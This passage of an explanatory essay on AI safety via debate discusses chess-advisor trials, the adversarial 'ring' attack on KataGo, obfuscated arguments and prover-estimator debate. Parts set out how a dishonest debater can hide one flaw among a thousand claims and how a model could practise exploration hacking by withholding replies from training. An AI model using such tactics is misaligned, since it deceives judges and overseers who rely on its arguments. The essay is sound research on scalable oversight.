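He had neglected the most direct reply, which was to capture the unprotected pawn with ...fxg4. AI D had mentioned this capture in its opening statement and given a line in which White then wins a rook for a knight. By the usual count, in which a rook is worth five pawns and a knight three, White finishes that line about one pawn ahead. The reader accepted this and wrote afterwards that he never questioned the capture. All his traps for the advisors concerned other replies.

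AI C could have contradicted AI D, but no one had asked it to. It came close when the reader bluffed about moving his king. It described nearly the same sequence of captures and said that Black would be slightly better off at the end, despite having less material. But AI C was discussing the king move, and the reader didn't connect its answer with h4.

Willis thought that asking AI C about the capture would have revealed the disagreement, although the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. The reader estimated that he would have needed at least two more questions to catch his mistake. But he also saw no realistic way he would have caught it, because he couldn't tell why Black was winning even after following the line for six moves by each side.

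The format is closer to two consultancies running side by side than to a debate. In a debate, AI C would gain by attacking AI D's claim about ...fxg4 without being asked. This would have solved the reader's first problem, which was that he looked for Black's best reply himself and looked in the wrong places. It might not have solved his second problem, because one advisor would then have said that White was better after the captures and the other that Black was, and the piece count favoured the liar.

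The advisors could also have played the position out, with AI D taking White and AI C taking Black. If they were equally strong, a two-pawn advantage would give AI C a good chance of winning, and the reader could see the result without understanding the reasons for it. Willis couldn't have tested this fairly by himself because he was writing for both advisors. He pointed out that both of them knew the reader was bluffing only because he knew it.

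### Who chooses the moves in a written line

A debater who writes out a line of play chooses the moves for both sides, whereas in a game between two debaters, each chooses only one side's moves. The line supports the debater's claim only if the opponent's moves in it are good, and the judge has to trust that they are.

AI B argued against ...Qc5 with a line of twelve moves, counting both sides', that stopped where White seemed to have defended successfully. AI A replied that AI B had stopped too early, added six more moves, and said that Black was now winning. It also proposed a different move for Black partway through the line. The judge then had to compare several continuations. If the two AIs had played the game out, AI B would have chosen only White's moves and AI A only Black's, producing a single continuation with a result.

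A judge checking a written line has to ask at every step whether the side to move had a better move. If each side has only three sensible moves per turn, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible lines after three moves by each side. A strong player can discard most of them at a glance, but a weaker player cannot, which helps explain why Willis's readers gave up so soon.

They resorted to general principles, such as keeping the king safe and avoiding weak pawns, but both advisors could cite these. After the exchange of queens in the fixed debate, White has two pawns on the same file, which chess players usually consider a weakness. AI B planned to attack one of them with a rook. AI A said the exchange had made the other pawn safer, because a black knight could no longer attack it. Both statements sound reasonable, and only the moves that follow can show which matters more. Like his readers, Willis saw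 that arguing over long lines wouldn't resolve the debate, but he also couldn't argue from principles alone, since both sides could probably do that equally well.

Land, a chess master who commented on the LessWrong trials, gives a simple example of a principle that is true but irrelevant. Suppose a white pawn attacks one of Black's knights. A weak player may recommend bringing out the other knight, because this develops a piece and attacks the pawn. The move does both, but it lets White's pawn capture the first knight.

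Land also warns that players often miss the best move because nobody has shown it to them. He sometimes asks students which of three moves is best, and they choose one and explain why, even though a fourth move would give immediate checkmate. A liar can exploit this by recommending a weak move and comparing it only with weaker ones. An honest debater can counter this by naming the better move, but has to find it first. When AI A left out Black's strongest continuation after ...Qc5, the reader rated about 1450 began to lose confidence in it because he had noticed that move himself.

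One commenter on Max's game concluded that debate is not a good safety technique. He argued that when the gap in ability is too wide, the judge can follow only general rules, which don't decide complicated cases. The trials support his description of weak judges more than his conclusion, because Zane had forbidden the advisors to play out the game and Willis's format didn't allow it. Another commenter thought chess was an awkward choice because debaters with enough time could play the position to the end.

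Zane planned to continue with single positions. *Suggestions for chess puzzles* asks for positions with one clearly best move, which would have avoided the problem with Willis's fixed debate. It prefers moves with a strategic advantage, because forced wins are often easy to verify. Judges would therefore have faced mostly the kind of claim that Willis's readers had found hardest. But few people volunteered as advisors. Zane never ran a third game, and LordWilmgaddark later added to *Deception chess*, a recruitment notice on Chess.com, that the organiser had cancelled the experiment.

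## A winning reply that a superhuman Go program missed

Zane, an ordinary club player, unsurprisingly missed Black's reply to the pawn push. A much stronger debater should miss fewer replies. Go is a good test of this because the best programs have been far stronger than people for about a decade. One of them has a weakness that amateurs can spot and avoid.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, yet it loses to human amateurs.

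### How the adversary learned

Given a position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. KataGo then uses the network to search through ways play might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

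The researchers changed self-play in two ways. First, the adversary trained only on its own moves, in games against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from them. Second, when the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that its opponent would play as it did. For this, the researchers had to be able to run KataGo on any position, but they didn't need to see inside the network.

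A program that starts from random play will lose every game to KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, moving to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Then they gradually increased KataGo's search.

The first adversary won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, any stone still on the board counts as alive. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed instead of capturing them. The adversary passed too and won, because the territory containing its stones didn't count for KataGo. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary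 against the corrected version.

### The ring

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary used this rule as follows:

1. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up to form a ring.
2. It surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures all of KataGo's stones in it.

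KataGo could save the ring by first capturing the small group inside it, a defense that human players easily see. But for most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures the ring.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

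A Go novice on the research team beat the adversary, which ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Another team member, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win.

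KataGo had played about 57 million games against itself without learning to protect its rings, but the adversary learned to capture them in only about a million. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration. To discover the trick in self-play, one copy of KataGo would have to make the odd moves that set it up. Those moves look bad unless the other copy will overlook the danger. The first copy has little reason to try them, because it predicts its opponent's moves with a network that overlooks the same danger.

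### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47% of games against the improved version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was the cause. They trained new adversaries against each defence:

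| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

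The last adversary used more computing power than its opponent because the new program had received relatively little training.

All the adversaries in the table won by capturing rings, though the rings differed in size and shape. Another adversary used a new tactic, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

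The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring can be captured. An amateur can make the saving move almost every time, whatever the ring's shape.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He has said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

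A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the top programs by pretending to play stupidly, even after giving them nine stones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his claim in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), but doesn't include any game records or the version of the program. His claim is consistent with the nine-stone win by Wang's team but doesn't show that the newest programs have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type of network that KataGo's developers have been releasing since May 2024.

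### Two copies with the same blind spot

Suppose Alice and Bob are both copies of the 2022 version of KataGo. Black has a large ring of stones that White can capture to win, but Alice claims that Black will win. Bob, playing White, also rates the ring as safe, so he plays elsewhere, Black wins, and the novice rules for Alice. The verdict is wrong even though all the conditions for playing out hold and both debaters play better than any human in ordinary positions. The novice might well have understood the danger if somebody had pointed at the ring.

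Bob might do better than this if the ring is already on the board, because he could stumble on the capture during play. The developers' defence relied on something similar, since starting self-play from ring positions teaches KataGo to protect its rings only if one copy sometimes captures the other's. Bob is much less likely to find the capture if he has to start setting it up a hundred moves earlier.

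Alice's claim could also be about her own play. "Black can win from this position" is about the best possible play by both sides, whereas "KataGo will win as Black from this position, whatever White does" is about how KataGo plays Black. The adversary refutes the second claim. The first can still be true, because the adversary often plays so badly in the opening that KataGo is far ahead and would win if it later protected its ring.

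The same difference matters for the landlord's lease. A tenant may find no loophole in the lease but notice that the landlord's letting agent never checks the dates on notices. Bob should look for the lease's most serious legal weakness if he is testing the claim that the lease is sound. If the claim is that the agent will enforce the lease, he should look for mistakes this agent makes, even if no other agent would make them.

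### Giving Bob a better chance

Training could reward Bob for breaking Alice's particular plan. Wang and colleagues took this approach when they trained the adversary against a frozen KataGo. The adversary succeeded despite being a poor Go player, so Bob may not need to be as strong as Alice if he can practise against her plan. Self-play gives him much less practice of this kind. After the 2026 match, Shin said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. That is only one opponent's impression, but a Bob who plays this way would be badly suited to setting traps.

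Alice has to commit to a plan that Bob can test repeatedly. If she changes it after he finds a flaw, he must search again, which takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that looks for varied situations where a fixed program fails and doesn't require training an adversary.

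The judge also has to decide which flaws count. The first adversary's passing trick was a real win under the computer rules, but it showed little about whether KataGo could defend its stones. If Bob earns the same reward for any flaw, he will tend to point out whichever is easiest to find.

More search helped KataGo detect some of the danger. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, and it found a winning move in eight of them at 500,000. They then gave it a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at one million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. KataGo was the defender in these tests, but Bob would use the same network to decide which moves to explore, so even with more search he would probably miss many of the same dangers.

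Searching beyond 600 visits per move didn't help the adversary either, but predicting its opponent more accurately did. Wang and colleagues found five games that the adversary had lost from winning positions. When its look-ahead simulated KataGo's search, instead of relying on KataGo's network alone, it found the right move in all five. Simulating ten visits was enough in one position, but another needed 100,000.

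Using a different model did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer had it too, even though it learned only from its own games. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. That adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. These percentages are small, but a superhuman program should beat a beginner every time. Human players have since used the same trick against several more programs.

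These programs all learned by self-play, so changing how they train may matter more than changing the network. Both research teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit. Neither team tested these methods on KataGo.

Language models offer a rough parallel. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a defender against an attacker model that writes prompts meant to make the defender misbehave. For one of the models, this cut the success rate of an automated attack called PAIR from 45% to 7.2%, and that of another attack, GCG, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The defence was mainly meant for attacks in readable text, such as PAIR's, and gave weaker protection against GCG, which often produces gibberish.

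### Exploration guarantees

Even with a well-designed reward, Bob can't learn to use a reply he never tries. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses this problem in its 2025 sketch of a safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The institute's sketch assumes an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't explored. The institute says it doesn't yet know how to obtain this evidence.

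The main risk it discusses is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, Bob might know a good counterargument but never use it because he doesn't want people to learn about it. KataGo wasn't deliberately avoiding the ring attack; it missed it because its training did little to make it explore such positions. In either case, the judge just sees that Bob doesn't make the winning reply.

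A natural response is that Bob will find these replies if training continues for long enough, because finding them wins debates. UK AISI expects this in general, but its argument requires three things:

1. Good enough debaters must be possible with a realistic amount of computing power.
2. Training must settle down, so that neither debater is still improving much.
3. The debaters must have settled close to the best strategies overall, and not merely on strategies that small changes can't improve.

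The third requirement is the hardest to check. UK AISI acknowledges that training could get stuck and that it has no good evidence otherwise. It guesses that exploration hacking is the more important danger but calls this "mostly a hunch". KataGo is a real example of training getting stuck, since tens of millions of games did not teach it to protect its rings. Wang and colleagues think that enough practice against adversaries could eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit, though nobody knows how much practice that would take.

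One of UK AISI's suggestions for looking for missed strategies is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see whether any would earn more reward. This could reveal a reply that Bob is deliberately withholding, but if Bob missed the reply because of a blind spot, a trusted model with the same blind spot would probably miss it too.

Another suggestion is to hold Alice's strategy fixed and train Bob further. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that the debaters hadn't overlooked a strong reply. Wang and colleagues ran nearly the same test on KataGo, which failed badly.

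Passing such a test is harder to interpret. In the nine-round defence, three of the adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safer. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those versions were no safer than the last version and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

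## Claims that no response works, and where obfuscated arguments arise

KataGo overlooked the ring attack and detected no threat. A debater can also be fairly sure that a winning reply exists but be unable to find it. Bob then has good reason to reject Alice's claim but no winning reply to show the judge.

This problem affects only one side of a dispute about a plan. The claim "The tenant can leave early by using clauses 4 and 19 together" can be proved by a *witness*, a single example that the debaters can play out. No single clause can prove the opposing claim, "The tenant has no way to leave early without paying", so it has no witness.

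Bob's failure to find a loophole is only weak evidence for this claim, so Alice has to argue that every reply fails. Sometimes one reason covers them all. If the cyclist carries her bicycle into the library, bolt cutters, saws and lock picks all fail because a thief outside can't reach it. Usually, though, Alice has to divide the replies into classes and rule out each class separately. Suppose the lease has 45 clauses and, for simplicity, that any loophole in it uses two of them. Each of the 990 pairs of clauses is then a class, and Alice adds ten more for ways out that depend on something else, such as local housing law, for a total of 1,000. The judge can follow her reasoning about any one class, but her conclusion is true only if the replies in all 1,000 fail.

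### Debates about icebergs and trains

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a circular train track. Barnes and Christiano hired judges online, choosing people who passed a short reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The debaters narrowed each dispute, one smaller claim at a time, to a question the judge could decide, and whoever won that question won the debate.

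The researchers found several ways for debaters to cheat and blocked most of them. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word early on and choose its meaning later. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question one of the speaker's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that point. But they found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater defending a wrong answer could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Their evidence is a handful of worked examples. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

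Bob can know that an argument is flawed without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody is known to have found them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She picks some number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if he could reliably say which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and factoring numbers like this would break a widely used form of encryption.

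The claim "no number divides this one" has the same form as "no reply defeats this plan", and a factor would disprove it. There is no quick test for loopholes as there is for primes, so Bob would probably know from experience that the lease has one. Perhaps he has read thousands of leases and can see that somebody pasted this one together from two others, which nearly always leaves a gap. Alice, a copy of the same model, can see it too, but the judge lacks that experience, and Bob can't turn his impression into steps the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano expect debate to work poorly for knowledge that comes from recognising patterns rather than from step-by-step reasoning.

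### Spreading one flaw over a thousand steps

Alice doesn't need to know where her own argument goes wrong, and her ignorance even helps her, because Bob can't get the answer by questioning her. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false statement *F*:

1. Alice picks another statement, *A*, which seems equally likely to be true or false.
2. She claims that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true then *F* is true. Together these imply *F*.
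3. If *A* is false, her first claim is wrong. If *A* is true, her second claim is wrong, because *F* is false. Exactly one of the two is wrong, and neither debater knows which.
4. She supports each of these claims with two more in the same way, using new statements. Exactly one of the four new claims is wrong.

After ten rounds, Alice has 1,024 claims, and only one is wrong. If Bob challenges one at random, he has about a one in a thousand chance of choosing it.

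The recipe for ordinary language is looser. Alice looks for a smaller claim that an honest debater might well make, and that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She assumes the claim, uses it to support her answer, and repeats. If her answer is wrong, she eventually accumulates enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. When Barnes and Christiano drew partial diagrams of honest arguments about the physics problems, two of the diagrams had about 30 steps with less than half the argument filled in. The debaters barely disagreed about individual steps. At most, one was about 100% confident in a step and the other 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

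### One fatal class in a thousand

Suppose clauses 4 and 19 together form the only loophole in the lease. A judge who checks one class at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. The chess player could have found the disagreement with one question about the decisive capture, but this judge doesn't know which class to check.

Checking more classes raises the judge's confidence only slowly. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the lease is equally likely to be sound or to have one loophole, then checks 100 classes and finds them all safe. This result was certain if the lease is sound, but 90% likely even if it has a loophole. The judge's confidence that the lease is sound should therefore rise only from 50% to about 53%.

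Estimates are no easier to use. If each of 1,000 classes is independently safe with probability 99.9%, the probability that all of them are safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the probability for each class is 99.99%, the probability that all are safe is about 90%. So if Alice estimates 99.99% for a typical class and Bob estimates 99.9%, the judge has to resolve a difference of 0.09 percentage points to decide whether the lease is probably sound.

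True and false safety claims therefore look alike to the judge. In both cases, Alice says every class is safe, Bob says there is probably a gap somewhere, and the classes the judge checks turn out to be safe. A dishonest Bob can claim there is a gap in a sound lease, and a judge who penalises him for not naming a loophole would also penalise an honest Bob who faces an obfuscated argument.

The judge could tell them apart by knowing how often Bob finds loopholes that exist. If he finds 95% of them, his failure to find one should raise the judge's confidence that the lease is sound from 50% to about 95%. Planting loopholes in similar leases and counting how many Bob finds would give an estimate of this rate, although planted loopholes may be easier to spot than those that careful drafters have missed. A reader of *Debate update* suggested having the debaters argue about whether the flaws in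 a particular argument are hard to find. The reply under the post was that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's reasons may amount to a feeling that one approach makes things messy. The judge would then have another claim that is hard to check.

The judge could have another AI model check all 1,000 classes. Barnes and Christiano recommend this whenever there is enough computing power, since it avoids a complicated debate. But if a loophole can combine five of the 45 clauses, there are already 1.2 million combinations. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, explains that an argument may be far too long for an AI system to write out in steps a person can judge, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Researchers had hoped that debaters could show the whole argument was sound by exploring a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that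 this works only if the argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the *prover*, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, doesn't have to find the false one. He says how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. For the lease, the debate would go as follows:

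1. Alice says that the lease is sound, and Bob gives a probability that she is right.
2. Alice says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides her claim into the 1,000 classes.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the classes. These include how the classes go together, so he can say that exactly one is unsafe without saying which.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each class as safe or unsafe. If the lease comes out sound more often than his first estimate implied, and Alice had said that his estimate was too low, she gains on average. If she named the wrong direction, she loses.
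5. Alice picks one class and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high.
6. The judge reads that class. Alice's reward is the difference between Bob's probability and the truth, counting a safe class as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. The reward is positive if she named the right direction and negative if she didn't.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. In a longer debate, the class she picks becomes the new claim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the claim is small enough for the judge to assess. The rewards grow each round, so what Alice gains by catching Bob late outweighs anything she lost earlier.

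Suppose the lease has one loophole and neither debater knows where it is. Bob says that the lease is certainly unsound and that exactly one of the 1,000 classes is unsafe, with each equally likely, so he gives any given class a 0.999 probability of being safe. His estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a class and says that 0.999 is too low. She gains 0.001 if the class is safe, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 if it is the loophole. Her average reward is therefore zero, even though Bob never found the loophole.

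If Alice knew that clauses 4 and 19 were the loophole, she could pick that pair, say 0.999 was too high, and gain 0.999. The method therefore requires Bob to know whatever Alice knows. Irving says this should hold if the debaters are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the method.

### What the theorem guarantees

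The theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* depends on how much an argument's conclusion can change when its subclaims are slightly wrong. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. When ρ is small, small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. The people running the debate choose the largest ρ they will allow, and the rewards grow by that factor each round.

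The theorem has two parts, for a debate with *d* rounds of division:

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable. If she is honest, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average reward to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error η.

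If η is small enough, Alice can earn the full reward only by answering nearly every question correctly. Soundness doesn't require her argument to be stable, so she gains nothing by making it obfuscated. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor that grows as η shrinks.

The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeated correction. It starts with equal probabilities for every answer, looks for a way Alice could tell Bob's estimates from the truth, adjusts the estimates to remove it, and repeats until she can no longer gain much. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good and reasonably small strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find it some other way. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so it is more useful for training debaters than for ruling on one lease.

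The first version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the others, and the main theorem didn't follow. Three researchers found the mistake and became coauthors. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as above.

### Whether the lease argument is stable

Some arguments are very stable. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. About 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so a study picked at random from the 400 would have a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The smallest error that can reverse the conclusion is therefore a quarter, so ρ is 4.

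The lease argument is about as unstable as an argument with 1,000 parts can be. If exactly one class is unsafe, and each is equally likely to be that one, Alice's answer for each class is wrong with probability 0.001, but her conclusion is certainly wrong because the tenant needs only one loophole. So ρ must be at least 1,000. It never needs to be higher, because the chance that some class is unsafe can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual classes.

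By the same definition, the claim "clauses 4 and 19 let the tenant out" has a ρ of 1, because it is wrong only if that one class is safe. The protocol therefore easily handles a refutation with a witness, no matter how many other classes there are.

The table shows the effect on a true safety claim. It gives Alice's average reward when she says that the lease is sound, in a debate with one round of division. I assume she calls Bob's estimates too low whenever he reports a loophole.

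| The lease | What Bob reports | Reward if the limit on ρ is 4 | Reward if the limit on ρ is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 0.0625 | 0.000001 |
| Sound | One loophole, location unknown | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One loophole | One loophole, location unknown | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 4, an honest Alice with a stable argument would earn at least 0.0625. But here Bob can reduce her reward to 0.001 by pretending that there is a loophole somewhere. She can prove him wrong about any class she chooses, but only by a thousandth. Her reward is then barely distinguishable from the zero she would earn by lying about a lease that does have a loophole.

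Raising the limit to 1,000 gives Bob a reason to be honest, because he now loses more points by making a false report than a true one. However, an honest Alice then earns only a millionth of a point more than a dishonest one, and training would have to detect that difference.

Dividing the lease more gradually doesn't solve the problem. Alice could split 1,024 classes in half, then split one of the halves, and so on for ten rounds. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but the instability multiplies to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A useful training signal would still require on the order of a thousand debates, about as many as with random checks. Gradual division is necessary anyway, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round.

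Barnes reached a similar conclusion in her comments on the 2025 account. She praised the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples, and said that any argument in which errors accumulate is "out". She thought the problem had always been how to accept honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. More hopefully, Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have been able to build more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

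Brown-Cohen and Irving described such a route in 2025, where enough independent evidence for each basic claim makes a stable argument possible. The corrected paper doesn't include that result. In any case, more evidence about each class would only reduce mistakes in judging that class. Three lawyers who read clauses 4 and 19 are less likely than one to miss the loophole, but if the loophole exists, it still defeats the lease.

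Alice could make her argument stable by claiming instead that at least 90% of the classes are safe. This claim has a ρ of about 10 if they are all safe, and the judge can test it with a few dozen random checks. It would be reassuring if tenants chose their way out at random, but much less so if the tenant hires a good lawyer, who will look for the one class that works.

### The cost of rejecting true claims

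*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents these rejections as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the only arguments for them are unstable. The landlord's lease would get the same result with or without a loophole, so the judge shouldn't treat the rejection as evidence of one.

The landlord can respond by simplifying the lease. A lease with ten clauses has only 45 pairs, and the judge can read them all. This may be an improvement, since a lease that is easy to check probably contains fewer surprises. But the landlord may have to give up clauses that protect against damage or unpaid rent, and the shorter lease might be worse overall than the longer one that nobody could verify.

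Rejecting a plan means doing something else instead, which may also depend on a worst-case claim. The landlord could leave the flat empty, for example, but nobody has shown that squatters can't get in. A judge who demands a stable argument for the lease but not for the empty flat favours the empty flat without showing that it is safer.

These drawbacks are smaller where a computer can do the checking. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that need human judgment. A computer can check a million cases as reliably as ten, so it doesn't matter that a single error would ruin the conclusion. This would suit a board game if a program can search all the remaining positions. It wouldn't help much with the lease, because predicting how a court would read clauses 4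 and 19 takes judgment.

### What the 2026 protocols add

Three papers from 2026 each reduce a different part of the work of checking an argument. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce how much the judge has to read. Combining 1,000 safe-or-unsafe answers into one verdict takes 999 simple steps, but by their formula the judge needs to read only about 13 bits, most of which identify where Bob is pointing. However, they assume debaters with unlimited abilities, so Bob always knows where to point. Their result makes an honest Bob's discovery easy to verify but doesn't help him make it.

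Li and colleagues address obfuscation directly. In their protocol, Alice divides her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ exceeds the agreed limit. Otherwise, he chooses a part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues there. He has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which part is false. If Alice's original claim is false, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

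This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Each debater also does best by being honest whatever the other does, whereas the estimator's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The protocol still can't accept the lease without a lot of work from the judge. If the limit on ρ is 4, Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if the lease is sound. If the limit is 1,000, Bob picks a class at random, so if there is only one loophole, he finds it on average once in 1,000 debates. Finding it with 99% probability would take about 4,600 debates, which is more work for the judge than reading all 1,000 classes once.

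Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for answers. For the lease, a judge who checks *m* classes can be at most *m*/1,000 more likely to accept a sound lease than a leaky one. To be right 90% of the time in both cases, the judge must check at least 800 classes. This is true even if Bob is honest and the judge can see Alice's whole argument.

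Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find a similar limit for a method with no second debater. A single untrusted system defends its answer, and the judge checks a few of the human judgments behind it. The method works if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of all the judgments behind it were wrong. They cite a proof by other researchers that no such method works for every problem, because a conclusion can depend on every judgment being right.

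Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume that conclusions are robust, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could reverse isn't very meaningful. Yet one of their own examples, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, doesn't meet this condition if one bad passage can ruin it. They also have a method for judgments that follow a simple algebraic formula, but nobody has such a formula for how courts read leases.

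Li and colleagues proved their limit for a Bob who can learn about a class only by asking for a human judgment on it. A Bob who is good at reading leases may notice that clauses 4 and 19 look odd together and check them first. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use abilities like this to get past their limit. Barnes hopes for a similar protocol, one that accepts a long argument when the debaters could quickly find any flaw in it and rejects it when they couldn't.

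## A guard and an unseen intruder: claims that depend on concealed choices

Checking a lease takes a long search because it could have many loopholes. With other plans, anyone can quickly list the opponent's possible replies, but the opponent keeps secret which one they will choose, and searching harder won't reveal it.

An invented example, with numbers small enough to check by hand, shows what debate can still do. A guard protects a building with two doors and can watch only one of them each night. There is loot worth 3 behind door A and loot worth 1 behind door B. An intruder secretly picks a door. If the guard is watching it, he gets nothing. If she is watching the other one, she loses whatever is behind the door he picked. Her losses are therefore:

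| | Intruder picks A | Intruder picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard watches A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Guard watches B** | 3 | 0 |

Alice proposes a plan for the guard, Bob argues against it, and the judge has to rule before the intruder arrives.

### The guard's best plan

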